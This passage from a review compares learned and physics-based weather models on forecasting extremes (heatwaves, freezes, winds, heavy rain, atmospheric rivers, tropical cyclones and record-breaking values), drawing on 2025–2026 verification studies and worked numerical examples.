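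Olivetti and Messori suggest that missing inputs may explain some of the weaker results from GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The models receive neither soil moisture nor sea-surface temperatures. Dry soil makes heatwaves hotter because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporating water. The models also did worse on the eastern sides of the oceans, where currents and cold water rising from below shape the local climate. The weaker results at high latitudes may come from the training, which weights errors by the area of each grid cell. Cells get narrower towards the poles, so an error at 60° north counts half as much as the same error at the equator. Olivetti and Messori did not retrain a model to test either idea.

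They also compared the hottest values in the forecasts with those in ERA5, and HRES came closest overall. Both learned models' hottest values were about 2 °C too low in North America. All three models made the coldest Arctic air 2–3 °C too warm.

AIFS is newer and does better, though not everywhere. In *Whose weather is it?*, Olivetti and Messori (2025) compared it with HRES and found it ahead in most regions. Messori and colleagues report that AIFS forecast temperature and wind extremes better at many locations, but HRES had lower errors at many points on land, especially at longer lead times. Olivetti and Messori also found that AIFS worked best in densely populated, high-income areas. ECMWF then checked ordinary temperature forecasts for summer 2025, and in *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) report a different pattern. AIFS did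 better at more than half of the grid points, but in the northern hemisphere its lead was most widespread over flat land and less widespread in high-income areas. This study used ECMWF's analysis as the reference, while the first used ERA5, so the effect of wealth is uncertain. AIFS's weakness over mountains is easier to explain, because its 31 km grid flattens peaks and fills in valleys.

Studies of a single event can favor either type of model. For the Texas freeze of February 2021, Huang and colleagues found that Aurora performed as well as the American GFS model one day ahead, but did steadily worse than GFS as the lead time increased to seven days. Pasche and colleagues studied the same winter storm and found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast outperformed HRES at several lead times. The two groups tested different learned models against different physics-based ones, and neither result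 is strong evidence about freezes in general.

*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared set of cases for comparing models. It covers heatwaves, freezes, severe storms, atmospheric rivers and tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024, and compares temperatures with weather station measurements where there are enough stations. It also includes marginal days, when the weather was not extreme, so that a model cannot do well simply by exaggerating. Its developers released a preprint and the code in May 2026, although Messori and colleagues describe the benchmark as unpublished.

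On marginal days for temperature, all the learned models that McGovern and colleagues tested beat HRES. During heatwaves, results varied by region. For the record-breaking 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, AIFS was the only learned model to beat HRES on the highest temperature at every lead time. No learned model beat HRES on the night-time lows, which matter because people who cannot cool down are more likely to die. In freezes, all models forecast the lowest temperatures poorly at longer lead times. McGovern and colleagues think this could be a warm bias or low predictability, and the forecaster's dilemma makes the two hard to separate when the cases are all real freezes. Future users of the benchmark also face a problem, because the current AIFS ensemble was trained on data up to 2024, which includes these events.

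The results most favourable to machine learning come from learned ensembles. In a test by its developers, GenCast had better Brier scores than the IFS ensemble for extreme heat, extreme cold and high winds. Mahesh and colleagues built very large ensembles from another learned model and matched the reliability of ECMWF's index of extreme weather, although their ensembles lagged the IFS ensemble by 12–18 hours on overall scores. Independent tests of learned ensembles on extremes are still rare.

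Beyond ten days, forecasts of extremes are weak whichever model produces them. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) examined 14-day forecasts of heat events in six major cities. Compared with climatology, the usual weather for the season, AIFS had a 41.5% lower RMSE and the IFS a 26.4% lower one. But climatology is by definition a poor forecast during a heatwave. Even persistence, which assumes that today's weather will continue, had a 17.3% lower RMSE than climatology, while Pangu-Weather's was 16.4% lower. The paper also warns that forecasts of extreme heat at this range are not reliably followed by actual extremes.

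Learned models seem to do worse in unusual situations. He and colleagues found that, on average, their learned models forecast the western United States better than physics-based ones several weeks ahead. But the learned models made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well. FuXi-S2S, a long-range version of FuXi, gave useful forecasts of Eurasian cold three to four weeks ahead, further ahead than the physics-based systems did. It was less skilful for a cold event whose circulation pattern had few parallels in the training data.

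### Wind

Olivetti and Messori found smaller differences between the models for wind than for temperature. The learned models did best in the tropics. HRES did better in several densely populated areas, including parts of the United States, China and northern India, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. HRES matched the strongest winds in ERA5 almost perfectly, while both learned models slightly underestimated them in every region.

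One cause may be that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecast the west–east and south–north parts of the wind separately. Suppose a front will turn a southerly wind of 20 m/s into a westerly wind of 20 m/s, and either is equally likely at the forecast time. A network trained on squared error forecasts the average of each part, which is 10 m/s. Together they give a speed of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 m/s, although the wind will blow at 20 m/s in both cases. The network therefore underestimates wind speed whenever the direction is uncertain, even if the speed is certain.

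A finer grid helps in forecasting strong winds. Bris, a learned model from Norway, has a fine grid over the Nordic countries and a coarse one elsewhere. Nipen and colleagues tested it on strong winds over Norway, using a version of the critical success index that corrects for hits expected by chance. Bris scored higher than the IFS, but for the strongest winds it scored lower than MEPS, the regional physics-based ensemble that Nordic weather services run. MEPS also forecast the windstorm Poly better than Bris did.

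Dahl and colleagues found a similar pattern in California, where they checked forecasts against weather stations instead of a reanalysis. For wind near the ground, the learned models were about as good as GFS and HRES, but all of them were clearly worse than West-WRF, a high-resolution physics-based model for the western United States. Mountains and valleys steer much of the wind in California, and a global model's grid smooths them out. West-WRF's advantage comes more from local detail than from physics, since the two global physics-based models did no better than the learned ones.

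Physics-based models can also make winds too strong. Over the South China Sea, Li and Du studied jets, narrow bands of fast wind in the lowest part of the atmosphere. ECMWF's model made the jets too strong and too large. Pangu-Weather made them too weak and too small, although it had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's model. Combining the two forecasts cancelled part of both errors.

Learned models forecast the wider weather pattern around a storm well. For major winter storms on the US East Coast, Spallone and Greybush found RMSEs up to 20–30% lower than those of traditional models. For days with severe thunderstorms, McGovern and colleagues combined each model's forecasts of atmospheric instability and wind shear (the change of wind with height) to map where severe storms were likely. They compared the maps with reports of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind. The learned models outlined the affected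 areas better than HRES and had fewer false alarms within them. But they forecast too much risk on marginal days, and most gave no earlier warning than HRES.

### Rain

Fewer studies compare the models on heavy rain, and most cover one country and a single forecast rather than an ensemble. A large part of the difficulty is finding accurate rainfall data to check the forecasts against. A reanalysis can estimate temperature well between stations because temperature changes gradually across a region, but it estimates heavy rain less reliably because a thunderstorm can drench one suburb and miss the next.

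ERA5 is less reliable for rain because it makes little direct use of rain measurements such as radar, as McGovern and colleagues explain. Its rainfall values come mostly from the physics-based model behind it and often differ a lot from rain gauge readings. Most global learned models train on these values, so a model can score well against ERA5 by reproducing rain that never fell or by missing a cloudburst that ERA5 also missed. Radar and satellite data also have limits. According to McGovern and colleagues, only the United States publishes quality-controlled radar data for nearly its whole area, and global satellite estimates arrive too late to check current forecasts. Wang and colleagues used satellite data to choose the 275 rain events in their benchmark but scored the forecasts against ERA5.

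Over China, Pan and colleagues found that AIFS had a lower RMSE than the IFS for rain one to five days ahead. For extreme rain, which model did better depended on the score used. Over Bangladesh, Hasan and colleagues found that GraphCast had the lowest RMSE and the highest correlation for rain one to three days ahead. For extreme rain, however, it had a lower critical success index than the ECMWF and GFS models, and a larger share of its warnings were false alarms. Smoothing alone would mainly cause missed events, because a smoothed forecast rarely reaches the threshold for extreme rain. The false alarms suggest that GraphCast also put heavy rain in the wrong places.

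Several groups have improved on this by adding detail:

- FuXi-Extreme uses a diffusion model to restore fine detail to FuXi's forecasts. In a global test by its developers, it beat both FuXi and HRES on extreme rain, wind and temperature, using scores based on hits, misses and false alarms.
- A regional learned model with a 6 km grid captured extreme rain from atmospheric rivers better than the IFS and better than the 31 km learned model it came from. It was competitive with West-WRF.
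- A version of FuXi's rain forecasts refined to 1 km beat HRES over China, but every model, including HRES, underestimated the heaviest rain.
- A diffusion model with a 4 km grid, fed by Pangu-Weather, beat GFS in several cases of extreme rain. Its developers did not test its probabilities, although it produces an ensemble.

In most of these tests, the learned model had a finer grid than the physics-based model, so these results do not show that learned models are better at equal resolution. The test of the 6 km model is the most informative because it included a high-resolution physics-based model, and the two performed almost equally well.

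The ensembles that Almeida and colleagues built from learned models also captured temperature extremes better than rain extremes.

The clearest gains come from combining machine-learning and physics-based models. For the North China floods of July 2023, Xu and colleagues used Pangu-Weather's forecast of the large-scale weather to drive a regional physics-based model. This gave useful forecasts of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall, with a lead time of up to 8.5 days, compared with 3 days when GFS supplied the large-scale weather. This is only one event, but it fits the other results, since Pangu-Weather forecasts the broad pattern well and a regional model can compute intense rain. A larger group of studies uses machine learning to correct rain forecasts from physics-based models, and Messori and colleagues report systematic improvements from that method too.

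### Atmospheric rivers

Meteorologists measure atmospheric rivers by integrated vapour transport (IVT), the amount of water vapour that the wind carries across each metre of width every second. A detection program outlines the areas where IVT is high and checks that the shape is long and narrow.

A smooth forecast can have a small error at each point and still get the outline of an atmospheric river wrong. For example, two forecasts might cover five points in a row across a river, with a detection threshold of 250 kilograms per metre per second of integrated vapour transport (IVT). One forecast is too smooth, and the other is sharp but places the river one point too far east.

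| | IVT at the five points | RMSE | Points above 250 | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real river | 100, 300, 700, 300, 100 | – | 3 | – |
| Smooth forecast | 150, 240, 500, 240, 150 | 102 | 1 | 33% |
| Sharp, misplaced forecast | 100, 100, 300, 700, 300 | 283 | 3 | 50% |

The smooth forecast has barely a third of the sharp forecast's RMSE, but its river is too weak and only one point wide. The sharp forecast's river has the right size and strength and overlaps the real river at two points.

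Real forecasts show the same split. Swenson and colleagues found that learned models were more accurate for integrated vapor transport (IVT) at grid points and for the location of atmospheric rivers, but they made the rivers too small, too weak and too smooth. Lopez-Marti and colleagues found that the physics-based model HRES was clearly better at detecting rivers, especially in the mid-latitudes and at short lead times, although the learned models had similar or lower IVT errors. Davis and colleagues found that HRES detected rivers along the US West Coast better than five learned models during the first four days. Aurora was the worst of the five at detection, despite having low errors for individual variables.

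McGovern and colleagues, however, found that the learned models' forecast areas of high IVT overlapped with the actual atmospheric rivers better than those of HRES in almost all cases. The learned models also predicted the rivers' position at landfall better in North America, but not in Europe or Australia. In one North American case, AIFS made the best three-day forecast of the learned models but missed an area of intense IVT over British Columbia that HRES predicted.

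Part of the disagreement may come from the reference data and the detection programs. McGovern and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, which favours the learned models. But Messori and colleagues point out that many detection programs were designed for physics-based models and reanalyses, so they may be biased against the smoother output of learned models. The finding that learned models predict location better seems more reliable than either side's claim about detection.

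### What the forecasts are worth to users

A city deciding whether to open cooling centres has to weigh the cost of opening them against the harm from an unprotected heatwave. Let C be the cost of protecting for one day and L the loss on an extreme day without protection. Assuming that protection prevents the whole loss, the total expense is

expense = (hits + false alarms) × C + misses × L.

*MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on short-range rain forecasts, uses this formula divided by the number of cases.

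Suppose a city has 10 extremely hot days in 100, and each one costs €100,000 if the city takes no protective action. Forecast A predicts 8 of the hot days and gives 6 false alarms, while forecast B predicts 6 and gives 2 false alarms. The numbers are invented, but A resembles HRES and B resembles AIFS.

| Strategy | Expense if protection costs €10,000 a day | Expense if protection costs €50,000 a day |
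|---|---|---|
| Never protect | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Always protect | €1,000,000 | €5,000,000 |
| Forecast A | €340,000 | €900,000 |
| Forecast B | €480,000 | €800,000 |
| Perfect forecast | €100,000 | €500,000 |

A is better when protection is cheap, because a missed day then costs ten times as much as a false alarm. B becomes better once protection costs more than about €33,000 a day.

Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes*, found this pattern for HRES and AIFS in some cities in Southern Europe. They tested forecasts of temperature and wind five days ahead for cities in Southern Europe and South Asia, from March 2024 to March 2025. Their code guide, *README* (2026), gives the 90th percentile as the main threshold, so the "extremes" occur about one day in ten. They checked the forecasts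 against ERA5, which probably helps AIFS.

Olivetti and colleagues also account for costs that build up over time. Several missed days in a row can do more harm than the same number spread out, and people stop trusting warnings after repeated false alarms. In the example, if two of B's four misses fall on consecutive days and the second costs twice as much, B's expense rises by €100,000. If protection costs €50,000 a day, this removes B's advantage over A. They found that such assumptions often changed the conclusions drawn from meteorological scores alone.

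An ensemble avoids much of this choice, because each user can pick the probability at which to act. Protecting costs C, and not protecting costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of an extreme. It is therefore best to protect whenever p is greater than C/L, as *GenCast* (2023) explains. In the example, that means acting above a 10% chance when protection costs €10,000 and above a 50% chance when it costs €50,000. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compared single and ensemble forecasts from a machine-learning system. For unusual warmth one day ahead, the single forecast was useful only to people with a C/L between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble was useful from 0.01 to 0.71.

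### Results by hazard

| Hazard | Better model | Lead times | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Learned overall, most clearly in the tropics; HRES in parts of North America and East Asia | Learned strongest up to days 5–7, then uneven | Fairly strong, but the main global study covers one year and uses ERA5 |
| Cold | Learned overall; HRES in Australia, New Zealand and Antarctica | Learned strongest up to days 5–7 | Moderate; individual freezes conflict |
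| Strong wind over wide areas | Learned or level | Mostly the first week | Moderate; few local differences are significant |
| Peak wind in storms | Physics-based, especially with a fine regional grid | Mostly short range | Moderate; regional studies and single storms |
| Heavy rain, global models | No clear winner | 1–5 days | Weak; few studies and poor references |
| Heavy rain, fine-grid or generative models | Learned ahead of coarser physics-based models; about level with a fine-grid one | Varies by study | Weak to moderate; unequal grids |
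| Atmospheric rivers, location | Learned | Up to about 10 days | Moderate; weaker in Europe and Australia |
| Atmospheric rivers, size and strength | HRES | Clearest in the first 4 days | Moderate; Extreme Weather Bench conflicts on area |
| Heat and cold at long range | Learned on average; physics-based for some unusual events | 2–4 weeks | Weak; low skill for both |

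## Which models forecast tropical cyclones better?

Learned models now forecast a tropical cyclone's track (the path of its centre) better than physics-based models do. Google DeepMind's cyclone model forecasts intensity (the strongest sustained wind or the lowest central pressure) about as well as the best physics-based hurricane models, but most other learned models make strong storms far too weak.

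### Why track and intensity are different problems

A cyclone drifts with the surrounding winds, which form patterns hundreds or thousands of kilometres across. A 28 km grid is fine enough to capture these patterns, and ERA5 represents them well, so a network can learn how they steer a storm.

Intensity depends on the core, where the strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. Suppose a line across one 28 km grid cell has 10 km of wind at 120 knots (222 km/h) and 18 km at 70 knots. The average is

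(10 × 120 + 18 × 70) / 28 = 88 knots,

so a Category 4 hurricane looks like a Category 2 on the grid. In Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, the ECMWF team gives the coarse grid as one reason why AIFS underestimates storms. The other is deterministic training, which smooths the core further.

Global physics-based models have the same trouble with coarse grids. Forecast centres therefore also run regional hurricane models with much finer grids. One of these is the American HAFS, which has two versions, A and B.

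### The 2025 season

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. After the season, it compares its forecasts and the models' forecasts with the best track. 2025 was the first year its forecasters used learned models in real time. The errors below are from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), converted from nautical miles to kilometres. Each row compares the models on the same set of forecasts. HCCA is a weighted blend of several models that corrects for their past biases.

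**Average track error in 2025 (km)**

| Basin and lead time | Forecasts | DeepMind | NHC official | HCCA | ECMWF, single run | US GFS ensemble mean | HAFS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 170 | 49 | 58 | 58 | 70 | 74 | 84 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 123 | 151 | 162 | 190 | 186 | 198 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 321 | 312 | 301 | 323 | 356 | 334 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 51 | 51 | 49 | 65 | 57 | 61 |
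| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 84 | 97 | 106 | 131 | 143 | 158 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 162 | 207 | 225 | 252 | 306 | 302 |

Three days ahead, DeepMind's model had errors about 35% lower than ECMWF's physics-based model in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Five days ahead, it kept that lead in the eastern Pacific but lost it in the Atlantic. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports a gain of a full day of lead time in the developers' own tests on storms from 2023 and 2024. NHC's figures are consistent with this at medium lead times. DeepMind's three-day error in the Atlantic was 123 km, almost the same as ECMWF's two-day error of 121 km.

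DeepMind's forecast is the mean of an ensemble, which has an advantage over a single run, but it also beat the mean of the American physics-based ensemble in every row. The official forecast is harder to beat because NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's output, along with everything else, before issuing their own.

Intensity was much closer. The baseline in the last column uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the usual behaviour of past storms.

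**Average intensity error in 2025 (knots)**

| Basin and lead time | Forecasts | DeepMind | NHC official | HCCA | HAFS-A | HAFS-B | ECMWF, single run | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 174 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 104 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 |
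| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 24.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind was the best single model for intensity up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it led only up to two days; from 60 hours on, at least one version of HAFS did better, and at five days HAFS-A's error was 28% lower than DeepMind's. ECMWF's physics-based model was no better than the baseline in the eastern Pacific and barely better in the Atlantic, so among the physics-based models here, only the specialised ones had an advantage in forecasting intensity.

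These tables compare one position or wind speed per forecast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested whole ensembles on cyclones from all ocean basins. They turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and a version of GenCast fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses outperformed it for 78%. For 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, the original GenCast outperformed it for 68%, and FourCastNet 3, a newer learned ensemble from Nvidia, for 58%.

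The map includes only ensemble members in which a tracking program found the storm. This probably did not favor the learned models, since the program found the 2025 storms in 79% of WeatherNext 2's members and 66% of the physics-based ones. But all the test cases were real cyclones, so the study doesn't measure false alarms. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite another benchmark in which the American physics-based ensemble had better probabilistic track scores than the learned ensembles tested.

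### The 2026 season so far

In preliminary figures for 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of all publicly available models, and its five-day errors were up to 30% lower than those of the official NHC forecast. Its intensity forecasts were about as good as NHC's, and HCCA's were better than both. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled the figures, which cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports them without sample sizes. NHC published its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026, so the full figures for 2026 will probably not appear before spring 2027.

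Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific. According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), the eastern Pacific had 10 hurricanes in 2026, eight of them major, in a year with one of the strongest El Niños on record. The Atlantic's only one, Isaias, did not become a hurricane until 7 October, a month after Franklin's cut-off, so the figures include no Atlantic hurricanes.

A forecast with lower average errors can still be harder to use if it changes a lot between runs. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than NHC, but its forecasts changed far more from one run to the next. NHC gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials cannot order and cancel an evacuation every six hours.

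### Hurricane Isaias

Isaias reached winds of 120 mph (193 km/h) in the Gulf and struck near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 hurricane. Early on, the physics-based models forecast a weaker, slower storm heading further west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while the learned models forecast a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or the Panhandle.

HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina, scored the ensembles afterwards. Its measure, the fair energy score, works like the CRPS but uses distances on a map, so it rewards an ensemble whose members are close to the real position without being too confident. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes three distinct groups:

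- DeepMind's models had by far the best scores at every lead time. Three days ahead, they had the time of landfall right to within a few hours, and their landfall position was also the closest.
- The learned ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service came second. They beat their physics-based counterparts by a wide margin on track, but were well behind DeepMind.
- The physics-based ensembles from the same two centres came last. Their landfall was too far west and at least 24 hours late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average.

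Because of the gap between the first two groups, one learned model's success on a storm is weak evidence of how another would have done. Nobody has yet shown what caused the gap. DeepMind's lead did not extend to intensity, where it did worse than NHC's blended forecast, the centre's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

### How much two seasons can show

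The samples in NHC's tables are effectively smaller than their forecast counts. NHC starts four forecasts a day, so the 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic were started over fewer than 15 storm-days. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm also tend to have similar errors. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two of the Atlantic's 13 named storms in 2025, or for the first five in the eastern Pacific. One or two storms could easily account for a difference like 321 km against 312 km.

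Intensity rankings also change from year to year. In the Atlantic in 2025, HAFS generally did better than two older American hurricane models, HWRF and HMON, but over 2023–2025 those two were the best individual models at most lead times. DeepMind's narrow lead over HAFS in the Atlantic could disappear in another year.

Its track advantage at two to three days is better supported, because it is large and appears in both basins. There is less evidence outside the Americas, because NHC does not cover the western Pacific or the Indian Ocean, and the 41 storms that Chalumeau and colleagues studied are spread over all basins.

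Many of the people who produced these figures, including Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on its model, published in *Nature* in August 2026. But track error leaves little room for judgement, since it is the distance between a storm's forecast and observed positions. Chalumeau and colleagues, who work mainly at the French research institute Inria and the insurer AXA, also found a large advantage in track forecasts.

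### Why most learned models make storms too weak

General-purpose learned models, trained only on gridded weather data, tend to match or beat physics-based models on track but do worse on intensity. Messori and colleagues cite several cases. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three learned models matched the American GFS on track but, unlike GFS, made the low-level winds too weak. For Typhoon Bebinca, a learned model forecast the track better than WRF, a regional physics-based model, but forecast the intensity worse. A combination of the two, weighted in real time, forecast the track better than WRF alone and the intensity about as well.

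FuXi and its sharper version, FuXi-Extreme, also forecast tracks better than HRES. HRES forecast intensity better when compared with best-track data, but Zhong and colleagues got the opposite ranking with ERA5. For example, a hypothetical storm's strongest wind could be 120 knots in the best track but 80 knots in ERA5. If a learned model forecasts 75 knots and a physics-based model forecasts 100, the physics-based model is closer to the best track, while the learned model is closer to ERA5.

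| Forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against best track |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, 75 knots | 5 knots | 45 knots |
| Physics-based, 100 knots | 20 knots | 20 knots |

For someone in the storm's path, the best track is the reference that matters.

ECMWF's own analysis has a similar problem. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the peak winds in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble were within 10% of those in the analysis on average. But ECMWF's single run had little or no skill in forecasting intensity when NHC verified it against the best track.

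### How DeepMind's model learned intensity

DeepMind trained its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, jointly on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and on IBTrACS, the international best-track archive, with nearly 5,000 past storms. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, the network produces a global weather map on a 0.25° grid for every six hours of forecast time, along with 16 quantities about cyclones, including whether one exists, its maximum wind, its central pressure and how far its strong winds extend.

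The network can therefore forecast a stronger maximum wind than a 28 km grid can represent. It can learn that a storm with a certain appearance on the coarse map, in certain surroundings, usually has winds of 120 knots, even if the map shows 80.

Chalumeau and colleagues found that the winds on the map were too weak in WeatherNext 2, a close relative of the cyclone model. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ECMWF analyses, which contain stronger storms than ERA5, but its storms still resembled ERA5's more closely. The storms were too weak in both wind and pressure, but the two varied together realistically, even though the training scored each variable separately. Their rank correlation was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the analysis. Best-track training seems to have closed most of the intensity gap in the cyclone forecasts, but the map's winds are still too weak.

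ECMWF's experience with AIFS supports this explanation. In 2025, AIFS's single forecast underestimated cyclones' maximum wind by almost 29 knots on average worldwide. Maier-Gerber and colleagues left AIFS unchanged and trained a small second system to predict its error from the forecast track, the forecast intensity and the weather around the storm. They trained it on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those from 2025. The correction reduced the bias to about 2 knots and cut the average error by two thirds, to around 11 knots, which was statistically indistinguishable from DeepMind's. The coarse forecast therefore already contained much of the information about intensity. In August 2026 the correction was still a prototype, and its first version covered the single forecast but not the ensemble.

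A fine grid may matter less for forecasting intensity than meteorologists had assumed. Google DeepMind reports that even a version with a 111 km grid performs well, and says the reason is an open research question. In August 2026 the company released the code and weights of WeatherNext Cyclones, WeatherNext 2 and the coarser version, so outside researchers can now study it. The company also increased its live cyclone forecasts from 50 members to 1,000 to capture rare outcomes such as sudden strengthening.

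### Rapid intensification

Rapid intensification is a rise in a storm's maximum wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. It can turn a modest storm into a major hurricane after people have decided to stay at home. The 2025 Atlantic season had 23 such episodes, which made up about 10% of NHC forecasts there.

Human forecasters still seem to predict rapid intensification better than models do. From 2023 to 2025, NHC's official forecasts caught more episodes in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, and had a higher critical success index, than the real-time models in its comparison. NHC didn't have DeepMind's model for the first two of those seasons, so this is weak evidence against that model. In the eastern Pacific, some hurricane models and model blends had lower intensity errors than NHC in these cases when forecasting more than 36 hours ahead, though there were few such forecasts.

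The uncorrected AIFS forecast had a wind speed error of around 70 knots for these storms. ECMWF's correction reduced this to about 23 knots, similar to leading learned models and close to the official forecasts. All the systems still underestimated the peak wind speed in some of the storms.

The best-known success for a machine-learning model is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 on 28 October 2025. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping NHC predict the storm's rapid intensification and landfall. According to Brennan, quoted in WeatherNation's *Atlantic Hurricane Season Closes Near Normal*, NHC gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall, and NHC's intensity forecasts beat every model at nearly every lead time. The model's contribution is therefore hard to separate from the forecasters' judgement.

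### Rain from cyclones

Much less is known about forecasts of rain, though flooding is often the deadliest part of a cyclone. An accurate track helps identify the region at risk, but not how much rain will fall there. NHC's verification covers track, intensity, the extent of strong winds and the formation of new storms, but not rainfall. The one direct comparison in the review by Messori and colleagues is from East Asia, where Oh and colleagues found that learned models underestimated the rain from typhoons.

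## Which models forecast record-breaking weather better?

Learned ensembles forecast record-breaking heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in two studies from October 2026, and one found the same for cold. Results for wind records are mixed. Older learned models that produce a single forecast do less well. They have larger errors on wind records than HRES, ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, and the ranking on heat and cold records depends on whether the forecasts are compared with ERA5 or ECMWF's analysis.

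The dispute began in April 2026, when Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that HRES beat three learned models. Three more studies followed, and all four define a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for that grid cell and calendar month since 1979, so an unusually mild January day can count as a heat record.

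| Study (2026) | Forecasts | Test year | Measure | Ahead on records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, April | HRES; GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi | 2020, partly 2018 | Mainly errors on records that occurred | HRES |
| Biegert and colleagues, June | The same four | 2020 | Information in the forecasts after recalibration, all days | Learned, especially GraphCast |
| Wessel and colleagues, October | IFS ensemble; WeatherNext 2, GenCast | 2022 | Probability forecasts of heat, all days | Learned |
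| Van Velthoven and colleagues, October | IFS ensemble; four learned ensembles | 2022 | Probability forecasts of heat, cold and wind, all days | Learned on heat and cold, mixed on wind |

Messori and colleagues side with physics-based models on records, but their verdict depends mostly on the April study and a few single events.

### Errors on the records that occurred

Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each month and each land cell outside Antarctica. In the 2020 ERA5 data, 162,751 cases broke these records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A case is one cell at one time, so a single large heatwave can produce thousands. Even so, only about one in 1,100 of all cases that year was a heat record.

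Over all days, the machine-learning models mostly had lower errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had a lower RMSE than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly every lead time up to ten days. The gap was widest in the first days and narrowed after day five. The pattern was the same in 2018, and also when only the largest record for each grid cell and month was included.

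The learned models also forecast too few records. Their forecasts for the record cases were too mild, and the shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin over the previous record. HRES was much less affected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models behave as if they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme value in their training data.

The main comparison scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis, a common convention meant to avoid penalizing a model for differences between the two datasets. To check whether this choice determined the result, the group compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's analysis, and scored all three against that analysis. The analysis broke the old ERA5 records in 170,136 cases of heat, 109,155 of cold and 338,235 of wind. HRES still performed best, even though GraphCast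 had an advantage because its developers had fine-tuned this version on analyses from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

Scoring only observed records rewards exaggerated forecasts, so the group also compared errors in cases where both HRES and this version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors, though there were far fewer of these cases. The group also shifted the forecasts up and down in steps, which helps a model whose forecasts are always somewhat too mild. HRES still had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall.

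In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study, called it a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the study, pointed out in the same article that the three learned models belong to an older generation. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records because they train on the same data. In slides for a May 2026 talk, they described their own tests of such ensembles as ongoing.

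### The same models after recalibration

In the same year, Biegert and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same four models. They recalibrated each model's forecasts with the method behind the potential CRPS, scored all days, and used ERA5 as the reference for every model. GraphCast beat HRES on records of temperature, wind, air pressure and rain at all five lead times from one to ten days.

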